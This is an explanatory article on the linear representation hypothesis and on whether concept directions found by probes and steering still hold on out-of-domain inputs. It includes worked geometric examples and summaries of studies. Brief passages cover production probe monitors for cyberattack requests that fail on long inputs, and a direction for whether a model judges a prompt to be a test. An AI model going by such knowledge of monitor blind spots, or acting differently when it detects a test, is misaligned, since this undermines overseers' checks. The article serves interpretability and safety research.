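# The linear representation hypothesis on out-of-domain inputs

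## Concept directions and unfamiliar inputs

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode high-level concepts, such as gender, truth or sentiment, as directions in the space of their internal activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have built many of their tools on this idea. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A typical study finds a direction using one kind of input. Whether that direction still represents the same concept on another kind of input varies a good deal from case to case.

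### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. That list is the network's activation at that layer. A language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, has an activation at every layer for every fragment it processes, and in current models each activation usually contains thousands of numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, 4,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. As in ordinary geometry, points in this space have distances and angles between them, and an arrow (a vector) leads from any point to any other.

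The standard example is older than today's language models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied a small network that had learned to predict words from 320 million words of broadcast news. For each word in its vocabulary the network held one fixed list of numbers, the word's vector or embedding. The arrow from "man" to "woman" turned out to be nearly the same as the arrow from "king" to "queen", so that

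king − man + woman ≈ queen.

The shared arrow is a concept direction, a vector that researchers take to stand for a concept, in this case the change from male to female. Any two points have an arrow between them, so the one from "man" to "woman" is notable only because it also makes the same change from a different starting word.

Mikolov and colleagues turned this into a test. Given a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c from the words' vectors and picked the word whose vector made the smallest angle with the result. With their best vectors, they correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" Guessing would get a small fraction of one percent.

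A correct answer to an analogy like the king and queen equation is somewhat weaker evidence for a shared direction than it looks. The usual version of the test forbids the three words in the question as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without this rule the word nearest the landing point was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases. For plurals, ignoring the arrow and taking the starting word's nearest neighbour scored 70%.

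These word vectors also differ from a modern language model's activations in that each word has a single vector, whatever the context. In a later layer of a modern model, the activation for "doctor" depends on the text before it, so a concept direction has to work across all the different activations the same word can have.

### Reading, steering and cataloguing

The simplest use of a direction is to read a concept off an activation. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold:

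score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where x is the activation, w the weights and d the number of dimensions. The weights form a vector too, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it, so training a probe is one way of finding a direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it on image classifiers; Azaria and Mitchell applied it in 2023 to the question of whether a statement given to a language model is true.

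Steering uses a direction to change an activation, rather than to measure how far the activation lies along it. While the model is running, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and the later layers process the result. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a well-known case from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, in which strengthening a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write more about the bridge.

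Both methods need someone to name the concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all the entries at zero for any one input. Researchers then name each entry after looking at which inputs activate it. For example, they might label an entry "female" if it responds to sentences about women. The label may not fit the entry's behavior on inputs unlike the ones they examined.

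### Some features or all of them

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people were using "linear representation hypothesis" to mean two different claims. The weak form is that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, and the strong form is that all of them are. A feature here is any property or quantity that the network represents.

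The weak form has plenty of support. The survey lists linear representations of gender, film review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the board state in a network trained on the game Othello. The strong form has run into counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months too. A circle suits a cycle because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them for arithmetic on days and months. The survey adds spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and, in an older type of recurrent network, shells nested like an onion for a word's position in a sequence.

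These exceptions concern the shape of a representation and have little to do with failure on new inputs. Engels and colleagues note that their circles still lie within a small linear subspace, though it has more than one dimension. If the circle of weekdays stayed in the same place across every kind of text, someone who knew its location could read off the day anywhere. Conversely, gender might follow a straight line in both news reports and fiction, but in a different direction in each. A probe fitted on the news would then fail on the fiction, even though the representation was linear in both domains.

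### What makes an input unfamiliar

A domain is a kind of input, defined by its subject, format, context or style. An input is in-domain if it comes from the same domain as the examples used to find the direction, and out-of-domain if it comes from another. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" to mean much the same thing. Both terms are relative to the data used to find the direction, not the network's training data, which is usually far larger. For example, fiction is out-of-domain for a gender direction fitted on news reports, even if the language model trained on millions of pages of fiction.

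Concept directions sometimes hold up well when the subject of the text changes. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares the direction from human-written to machine-written text across several collections of writing. The direction is broadly the same in most of them, even though the Reddit posts sit well apart from the rest. The results are less encouraging in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which tested whether probes could tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The separation between the two weakened when the probe's training data left out the dataset being tested. It largely collapsed when the training data came from a different task, especially for long answers. Probes trained and tested on each dataset separately could still do well, so the activations still contained the information, but in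 a form that the old weights no longer detected.

The prompt can also change while the questions stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false answers to simple science questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers, after which the false answers fell on the "factual" side.

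Unfamiliar images may differ from familiar ones in visual style. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether changing two to three shifts a network's representation in the same direction for handwritten digits as for raised fingers. Across 46 image networks, they nearly always found a consistent direction within each style, but the direction often differed between styles.

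Finally, an input may combine familiar parts in a new way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to men and one that responds to doctors would behave identically on this data. A researcher who found one of them could tell which it was only by testing it on a female doctor or a man with another job.

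### An early warning from word embeddings

Early evidence of the problem came from word embeddings about a decade ago. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) presented a method for computing word vectors from counts of which words occur near which. Its vectors, trained on 42 billion words, correctly answered 75% of the 19,544 questions in the popular Google analogy test. Two years later, *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) tested GloVe on a broader set of questions, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), and GloVe scored 28.5%. BATS has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, divided equally among inflection (student, students), word formation (able, unable), dictionary relations such as synonyms (sofa, couch) and knowledge of the world (Athens, Greece).

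The 75% and 28.5% scores come from two different sets of GloVe vectors, so the comparison people usually quote is not quite direct. But Gladkova and colleagues also ran their own vectors on the Google test and got 80.4%, so the gap is real.

Much of the difference comes from what the tests contain. More than half of the semantic questions in the Google test are about countries and their capitals, one of the relations that embeddings capture best. In a second, count-based model that Gladkova and colleagues examined in detail, accuracy on capitals ranged from 69% to 79% depending on the settings. Accuracy was between 20% and 25% on male and female pairs such as actor and actress, the textbook example of a concept direction.

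This result bears only partly on unfamiliar inputs. Most of BATS consists of relations that the Google test lacks, so the low score mainly indicates that many relations do not correspond to a single direction, which is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. It does not show that a direction that works well for some words fails on new ones. The test is also a crude measure, as Linzen had shown. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measures the consistency of directions separately from other properties that affect the usual score, and concludes that several standard embeddings do have consistent directions for the relations in BATS. The 28.5% may therefore understate how regular the embeddings are. Even so, the result shows that a high score on one set of examples is weak evidence about performance on a set with a different make-up.

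The gender direction provides a more direct example of overreach. Researchers had used it to look for bias, most famously in the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) points out that this reading assumes that the difference between "man" and "woman" encodes gender and that it still does so when applied to occupations. The same method completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples", though "apple" and "apples" don't differ in gender. The method returns a word close to the starting word whether or not the concept applies, and nothing in the answer shows whether the direction still encodes gender there.

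### From tidy datasets to everyday use

Modern probes share that weakness, because a weighted sum produces a score for any activation. The datasets used to build them also tend to be small and tidy, because researchers need examples that differ in the concept they want to isolate and in as little else as possible. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, wrote yes/no questions, balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no", and removed the ambiguous ones by hand. People would like to rely on concept directions for much messier inputs.

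Monitoring shows most clearly why this matters in practice. A probe works on activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it takes far less compute than running a second language model to check every request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes on Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, and that broad generalisation required both a suitable probe design and training on diverse data. Google has since deployed monitors informed by these findings.

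Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty because their activations come from a particular kind of text. A 2024 case study, cited in the position paper by Lee and colleagues, found that what a sparse autoencoder captured of a model's tendency to refuse requests depended on whether the text was chat or ordinary web pages. A list of features made from one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to another, even for the same model.

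Researchers hope that such a catalogue will let them interpret two features separately and then predict what the model will do when both are present. Lee and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a feature that appears to represent gender no longer corresponds to gender at all when the context concerns a person's profession. A researcher who had interpreted the gender and profession features separately could not then predict the model's behaviour when both were present, because the interpretations would not hold in combination.

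## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

Suppose a gender direction fitted on news reports fails on fiction. This doesn't refute the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode some features as directions, because gender in fiction may not be one of those features. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that this explanation is always available, so no experiment can refute the weak form as researchers usually state it. The strong form, which says that networks encode all features as directions, is easy to refute, and the circular representation of weekdays already counts against it. Neither form helps much in deciding whether to trust a particular probe on a particular kind of text.

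### Model, layer, feature and inputs

The survey proposes replacing the general hypothesis with many narrow ones. Each must specify the model, where in it the activation comes from (usually a layer), the feature, and the input distribution to test it on, because changing any of these can change the result.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is described. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but on the same network they distinguished "my" discs from "yours" with 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. Two studies of "gender" can likewise test different features if one examines the step from "king" to "queen" and the other examines bias in sentences about nurses. The choice of layer can also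 affect the result. The survey cites work on a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for features such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15.

With the four items fixed, the survey defines representation formation. The model represents the feature linearly if there are weights W and an offset b such that

E over x from D of [ ℓ( W·emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here emb(x) is the activation for input x at the chosen location, y(x) is the correct value of the feature, ℓ is a measure of error, and E is the average over inputs from the distribution D. The tolerance ε is the largest average error that still counts as success. For a yes/no feature, ℓ can be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average is the error rate, and ε = 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy. The tolerance has to be fixed before the test, because otherwise someone could raise ε after a failure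 and call the result a success.

The formula lets the researcher choose W and b after choosing D, so gender could satisfy it with one direction on news reports and an unrelated direction on fiction. To claim that one direction covers both, the researcher has to make D a mixture of the two, and the proportions then affect the result. Suppose the mixture is 90% news and 10% fiction, with equal numbers of men and women in each. A probe that is perfect on the news and at chance on the fiction has an overall error rate of 5%, so it passes at ε = 0.05. A researcher interested in fiction therefore needs to measure the error rate on fiction separately.

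Whether the model uses what it represents is a separate condition. To test it, the researcher takes a direction that satisfies the formula and specifies an intervention, such as steering with that direction. The model uses the representation over D if the intervention changes the output as a real change in the feature would. A probe alone cannot establish this, because an activation may contain information that later layers don't use. This condition also refers to D, so steering on news reports tests it only for news reports.

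### Shared subspace, measurement, intervention

The best-known earlier formalisation names no distribution at all. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things that people had meant by a linear representation:

- Subspace: the arrows from "man" to "woman", from "king" to "queen" and between all similar pairs lie along one line.
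- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the concept.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They connected the three with counterfactual pairs, meaning pairs that differ in one concept and nothing else. The connection rests on how a language model chooses its next word. It compares its last activation, λ, with a fixed vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(word)). Dividing one word's probability by another's and taking the logarithm gives

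log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = λ·( γ(queen) − γ(king) ).

Suppose the subspace claim holds, so that γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the rest are all positive multiples of one vector. The right-hand side is then a multiple of the product of λ and that vector, which is the score of a linear probe. The vector for intervention usually differs, because it has to raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting, for example, the odds of French over English. Park and colleagues proved that the two vectors coincide under a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

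They tested this on Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. For every concept except the one from a thing to its part, the pairs lined up with the average of the other pairs much better than random word pairs did. A direction from French to Spanish, computed from single words, also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. When they added the gender vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

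Park and colleagues' definitions refer to all counterfactual pairs and all contexts, but they guarantee less about new domains than this wording suggests. The word vectors are fixed weights of the model, so changing the input from news to fiction cannot make the equation for "queen" and "king" fail. But the equation describes the model's preference between two next words. Someone monitoring text usually wants to learn something else from a middle layer, such as whether the passage is about a woman, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address those layers. Their pairs also don't suit every concept, since "about an animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the formalisation to such cases.

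Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A feature may be a displacement between activations, a set of probe weights, one term in a sum of many overlapping directions, or a subspace of several dimensions. Researchers often treat displacements and probe weights as the same kind of object because a computer stores both as lists of d numbers.

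A change of units affects displacements and probes differently. Suppose a displacement and a probe are both (1, 1), and we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10. The displacement becomes (10, 1), but the probe's weights must become (0.1, 1) to keep giving the same scores. The two vectors were identical and are now about 79 degrees apart, although the activations contain the same information. At some points inside a network, such a change has no effect on the output if the next step compensates for it.

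A probe that works on fiction is not yet evidence that adding its weights to an activation will steer the model on fiction. Yao and colleagues want each study to state which object it means, how it obtained the object, at what point in the network, and which changes of coordinates leave the conclusion intact. One objection is that researchers study one particular trained network, and its geometry is a fact like any other. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that the finding is then about that network and needs checking on other training runs before anyone generalises it. That is a mild restriction for a team testing a monitor on the one model it has deployed.

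### Two domains

Once the inputs come from two domains, A and B, "the concept has a linear representation" can mean three things:

- Local linearity: each domain has some direction that works, possibly a different one in each.
- Global linearity: a single direction works in both.
- Transfer: the direction that a researcher fitted on A works on B without refitting.

If a direction works on domain A and transfers to domain B, global linearity holds, and global linearity implies local linearity. The converse of each implication is false, as an example in two dimensions shows. In domain A, inputs with the concept (positives) lie at (1, 0) and inputs without it (negatives) lie at (−1, 0). In domain B, the positives lie at (0, 1) and the negatives at (0, −1).

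A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 separates A perfectly. In B it gives every input a score of 0, so it does not separate positives from negatives. The probe (1, 1) gives every positive in either domain a score of 1 and every negative a score of −1. Global linearity therefore holds in this example, even though the first probe fails to transfer from A to B.

The probe fails on B because of how it was fitted. The second coordinate never varies in A, so every probe of the form (1, k) does equally well there. Standard fitting methods penalise large weights and therefore give k = 0. The probe would have classified every case in B correctly with any positive k, and none correctly with any negative k. Pooled training, which fits one probe on examples from both domains, would have given (1, 1).

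The example also shows that the measurement sense can hold when the subspace sense fails. One probe reads the concept in both domains, but going from negative to positive moves the activation by (2, 0) in A and by (0, 2) in B, which are at right angles. Whether steering with A's displacement works in B depends on the later layers. Adding it to a negative from B gives (2, −1). A later layer that reads the concept with weights (1, 1) gives this a positive score of 1, but one with weights (0, 1) still gives −1.

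Now let B reverse A, with positives at (−1, 0) and negatives at (1, 0). A linear probe can still separate the classes perfectly within each domain, but no single probe can classify both domains correctly. Neither can any other rule that uses only the activation, because (1, 0) is positive in A and negative in B.

A real network might well mark the domain somewhere in the activation. Add a third coordinate, equal to 1 in A and −1 in B:

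- positives: (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1)
- negatives: (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1)

All four points are now distinct, so the activation contains enough information to classify them correctly, but a linear probe still fails. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − t, where t is the threshold. Both positives must score above 0, so the sum of their scores must also be above 0. The weights cancel in that sum, leaving −2t. Both negatives must score 0 or less, but their scores also sum to −2t, so no value of t classifies all four points correctly.

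This is the XOR (exclusive or) pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two signs agree, and neither sign is informative alone. Multiplying the first coordinate by the third always gives the right answer, but a linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it can't calculate that product. It could read the product if the network had already stored it in a fourth coordinate. With only three coordinates, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly, which would still count as a linear representation under the survey's formula at a tolerance of ε = 0.25.

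A milder failure occurs when the direction carries over to B but the threshold does not. Suppose B's positives lie at (4, 0) and its negatives at (2, 0). The direction (1, 0) still puts every positive in B above every negative, so the AUROC within B (the chance that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative) is 1. But A's threshold of 0 labels everything in B positive, and no single threshold separates the classes in both domains. A claim of global linearity should therefore specify whether it includes the threshold. The survey's formula includes it, since it has one b for the whole distribution.

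| Positives and negatives in B | A probe that works in B | One direction for both domains | A's probe, (1, 0) with threshold 0, in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | scores everything 0 |
| (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | none | gets every case wrong |
| (4, 0) and (2, 0) | (1, 0), threshold 3 | (1, 0), with separate thresholds | labels everything positive |

Each claim needs its own test. If a probe fitted on B fails on fresh examples from B, that counts against local linearity. If separate probes succeed in both domains but a probe trained on the pooled data fails, that counts against global linearity. If A's probe fails in B, that refutes only transfer, although people often report it as evidence that the concept has no common direction. Comparing the directions fitted in each domain doesn't show whether a common direction exists either, because they are at right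 angles in the first row of the table, where a common probe exists. Sonthalia and colleagues found different directions for different styles of image, so global linearity remains an open question there until someone looks for a shared readout. The "opposite day" conversation looks more like the reversed arrangement.

### Next-word prediction as a source of common directions

The two-dimensional example gives no reason to expect one arrangement over another, but a theory of training might. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes one based on a simplified picture of language. Each word corresponds to a combination of yes/no concepts, such as royal and female. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The model learns a vector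 for each context and each word, and predicts the next word from their products, as in the equation for "queen" and "king".

Their first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. If the model has learned the same odds of female to male in all of these contexts, whatever other concepts the word carries, then γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) have the same inner product with every such context vector. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space these context vectors span, so they are equal, and hence parallel, within that space.

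The odds are equal if the concepts are statistically independent in the training text, which gender and profession clearly are not. For concepts that depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, where n is the number of other concepts directly linked to the one in question. With no links, the limit is one dimension. If gender has even one link, the limit rises to two, and this argument no longer rules out a gender direction that changes with the linked concept.

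The other argument is about gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its error. When the context means the next word must be female, "king" should get a probability of zero. The model's formula can't produce exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the vectors for "queen" and "king" further apart. In problems of this kind, gradient descent is known to converge on the direction that separates the two sides by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts rather than the word pair, so every male–female pair ends up with the same one, whether or not gender is independent of other concepts. The proof covers only a simplified part of training, with two contexts that fix the concept in question and leave all others open.

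Simulations suggest that the tendency holds beyond the proof. With three to seven concepts and every combination present in training, the average cosine similarity between a concept's arrows was at least 0.97 for both words and contexts, where 1 means perfectly parallel. Jiang and colleagues then left out some combinations of concepts, as real text does. For words, the similarity was 0.95 with ten concepts and 0.90 with twelve, but for contexts it fell to 0.78 and 0.55. They suggest that the larger problem may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations caused the misalignment. If the missing combinations are the cause, the result matters a good deal for out-of-domain inputs, because probes work on contexts and unfamiliar inputs often combine concepts in new ways.

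Support from a real model is weak. An experiment on LLaMA-2 used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, and compared the vector between the two contexts with the vector between the two differing words. The average cosine similarity was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but 0.042 corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees.

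The theory has two limits that matter for out-of-domain inputs. It treats the network as a lookup table with a separately learned vector for every context, and its main results assume that training covers all contexts. A context that never appeared has no learned vector, so the theory makes no prediction about it. The theory also describes only the final layer, where the model compares its activation with the word vectors. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and list this mismatch as an open problem.

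*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem about models that produce the same output distribution. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all of these models or none of them. A finding about one model would then carry over to the others, but the theorem does not show that a direction found on one kind of input also holds for another.

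### What a linear readout guarantees

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) look for the explanation in the network's design instead of its training. They study the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its layers add their results to a running activation, and some of the steps that read from this activation are linear, including the final comparison with the word vectors and the part of attention that copies information from one position in the text to another. Their theorem is that any feature the model reads through such a linear step must occupy a subspace that stays the same in every context, which seems to be the guarantee one would want for an unfamiliar input.

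To prove this, let h(c) be the activation in context c, and suppose that a weighted sum w·h(c) gives the value of the feature. Two contexts with the same value have the same weighted sum, so the difference between their activations is at right angles to w. Everything relevant to the feature therefore lies along a subspace that w determines, and w does not depend on the context.

The theorem assumes global linearity, because its definition of a readable feature requires one linear readout that gives the right value in all contexts. If a gender readout worked on news and failed on fiction, gender would not count as readable over the two together, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem is compatible with the reversed domains for the same reason. It is also compatible with the case where the readout (1, 1) works in both domains but the concept moves activations in one domain at right angles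 to how it moves them in the other, since an invariant readout does not imply an invariant displacement.

Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features which work through nonlinear steps, such as the part of attention that decides which positions to read from, may not behave this way. They also leave open when the subspace narrows to a single direction. One of their experiments shows how much the linear step matters. They trained a small transformer to do modular division, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output step. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. Ordinary transformers also have nonlinear parts in every layer, so a feature can be useful to them without being linear.

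Their experiments on language models bear on unfamiliar inputs more directly than the theorem does. They took a direction from the activation for a bare word such as "France" and tested it on descriptions that avoid the word, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, with no training on descriptions, this method correctly classified 83% of descriptions among five countries, 84% among six animal classes, 52% among six emotions and 54% among six cartoon characters. Guessing would give 17% to 20%. These results come from the best attention head (one of many parallel units that do the copying) for each task, and picking the best of so many inflates the accuracies. Directions from single words still classified whole phrases well above chance, though much better for some concepts than for others.

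### Common and rare pairings

A network's exposure to the content during training may explain some of that variation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one from a country to its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to build a linear map from the model's activation for the subject ("France") to its final activation just before it outputs the object ("Paris"). They then tested whether edits computed from the map could change the model's prediction, for example from the trumpet to the guitar as the instrument Miles Davis plays. The map's causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

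They used models with public training data, so they could count how often subject and object had appeared together. The average count for a relation correlated strongly with its causality score (r = 0.82), more strongly than the counts for subjects or objects alone. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the model reached that count early or late in training made little difference. Countries and their largest cities were among the relations with high scores, while stars and their constellations scored low.

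This evidence differs from the rest because it concerns content that is rare in the network's own training data. A direction may fail on a text because the researcher fitted it on something else, and refitting can then help. But if the network has seldom seen the content, there may be no good linear representation to find, and local linearity itself is in doubt. The finding is a correlation, though, and some relations had good maps below the thresholds. It also concerns maps between whole activations, which are more complicated than a single direction for gender or truth, and nobody has shown that the same thresholds apply to single directions.

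## Choosing the data and fitting a direction

To find a gender direction, a researcher needs sentences about women and men, a layer and a position in the text at which to record activations, and a formula that turns those activations into a vector. Each choice rests on an assumption that may hold in the original domain but fail in another.

### Contrasting examples

Counterfactual pairs are the cleanest way to isolate a concept, and a study may need only a few. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to compute a direction for whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, then tries the direction on four datasets that none of the pairs came from.

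*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* points out that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever the two share. Any property that changes along with the concept remains. If the test-like prompt in each pair is also the more formal one, the vector contains formality too. Pairing helps only by balancing the data. The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two group averages, so shuffling the pairs would give the same vector.

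Pairs are hard to write for some concepts, such as whether a model's solution to a problem is correct. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) instead compares different attempts at the same problem. It subtracts each problem's average activation, which prevents a direction for success from just picking out the easy problems. It also keeps all attempts at a problem together in either the training set or the test set.

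The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of positives. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) fitted directions using ordinary responses as negatives, but also tested them on harder negatives that use a related word in another sense. For a concept about finance, a harder negative might be a text about a river bank. A direction fitted only against easy negatives can reflect any difference between them and the positives, including vocabulary.

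### Layer and position

Most researchers try many layers and keep the best. If they choose the layer using the same scores they report, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* acknowledges doing, the result is somewhat too high. In out-of-domain tests, choosing the layer that works best in domain B also uses labels from B, so the score no longer measures how well a direction found in A alone would have done.

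The usual options for position are to take the activation at the last word fragment, average the activations over all fragments, or score each fragment and keep the maximum. Taking the last fragment assumes that new inputs end the same way as the data used for fitting, but a chat prompt, for example, ends with fixed formatting markers that a web page lacks. Averaging dilutes a brief mention in a long document. The maximum can rise but not fall as a text gets longer, so a threshold set on short texts tends to produce more false alarms on long ones.

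Using the last position or the average can affect whether there is a stable direction to transfer. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions separately on two halves of a dataset and measured their agreement, where 1 is perfect. For one model in English, the agreement was 0.86 using the last position and 0.72 using the average. In Hausa it was 0.71 and 0.40, and in Yoruba the last position gave only 0.11. If two halves of one dataset produce such different directions, we can learn little about a new domain from a direction's failure there.

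### Three formulas

The simplest formula is the difference of means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negatives. It uses only the centres of the two groups and ignores how the examples spread around them.

Logistic regression turns the score w·x + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). It uses every example to adjust w and b until the probabilities are close to 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because it optimises classification in the training domain, it will use any property that helps separate positives from negatives in that domain.

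Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for the spread:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The matrix Σ records how much the activations vary within each group, and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on noisy directions and increases it on steady ones. This assumes that both groups have the same spread and, for transfer, that the spread is the same in the new domain. A direction that barely varies within the groups in news reports gets a large weight, so if it varies more in fiction, the scores there may swing widely. With 4,000 dimensions, Σ has about 8 million separate entries to estimate. Researchers with fewer examples than dimensions have to add a small constant to its diagonal before they can invert it.

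When the two groups of examples lie far apart, the choice of formula may make little difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on two models. The two methods' directions had average cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The 0.80 came from the model whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more, where logistic regression had turned its direction to separate the overlapping examples.

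Some evidence suggests that the difference of means transfers better to new domains than logistic regression does. In the English comparison of data halves, its agreement was 0.86, against 0.52 for logistic regression, although the researchers had not chosen the layer to suit logistic regression. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fitted both on textbook prose and tested them on other kinds of medical writing. The two performed almost equally well except on clinical notes, which are full of shorthand. There the difference of means had the higher AUROC on all four models, by 0.07 on average. It was also among the best methods for detecting concepts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, which supplied only 144 training examples per concept. So few examples leave thousands of weights poorly determined, and the difference of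 means has less freedom to fit chance patterns in the sample.

### A confound in two dimensions

That advantage disappears when the centres of the two groups are misleading. For example, suppose the concept c and a confound s are each +1 or −1, and the activation is (c, 2s), so the confound changes the activation twice as much as the concept does. In the training domain, s equals c in 90% of cases.

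Among the positives, s averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their mean activation is (1, 1.6). The negatives have a mean of (−1, −1.6), and the difference of means is therefore (2, 3.2). The score of an activation is

2c + 3.2 × 2s = 2c + 6.4s,

which always has the sign of s. The probe is right whenever s happens to equal c. That gives 90% accuracy in the training domain, 50% in a domain where s is independent of c, and 0% in one where s is always the opposite of c. The concept's representation is the same in all three domains, and (1, 0) would read it perfectly in each.

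Logistic regression without a penalty can find (1, 0) because 10% of the cases are mismatched. Any positive weight on the second coordinate raises the score of a positive with s = +1 and lowers the score of one with s = −1. As training continues, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the remaining error, and the fit approaches the direction that treats both kinds equally. But a strong penalty keeps the weights so small that the fit depends almost entirely on the averages, and the direction approaches (2, 3.2) again.

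Linear discriminant analysis comes out in between. Suppose we add independent noise with variance v to each coordinate. The confound already varies within each group, with variance 1.44, so the formula gives

w = ( 2/v, 3.2/(1.44 + v) ).

For v = 0.1 this is about (20, 2.1), which puts most of its weight on the concept. For v = 1 it is about (2, 1.3), and a typical mismatched positive at (1, −2) is misclassified, with a score of about −0.6. The correction works here only if the concept's coordinate has fairly little noise.

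If s always equals c in the training data, no formula can determine from that data whether the direction should follow s or c. The researcher whose data contain only male doctors has this problem. Every direction with a positive score at (1, 2) fits the data perfectly, and only an example where s and c differ could rule any of them out.

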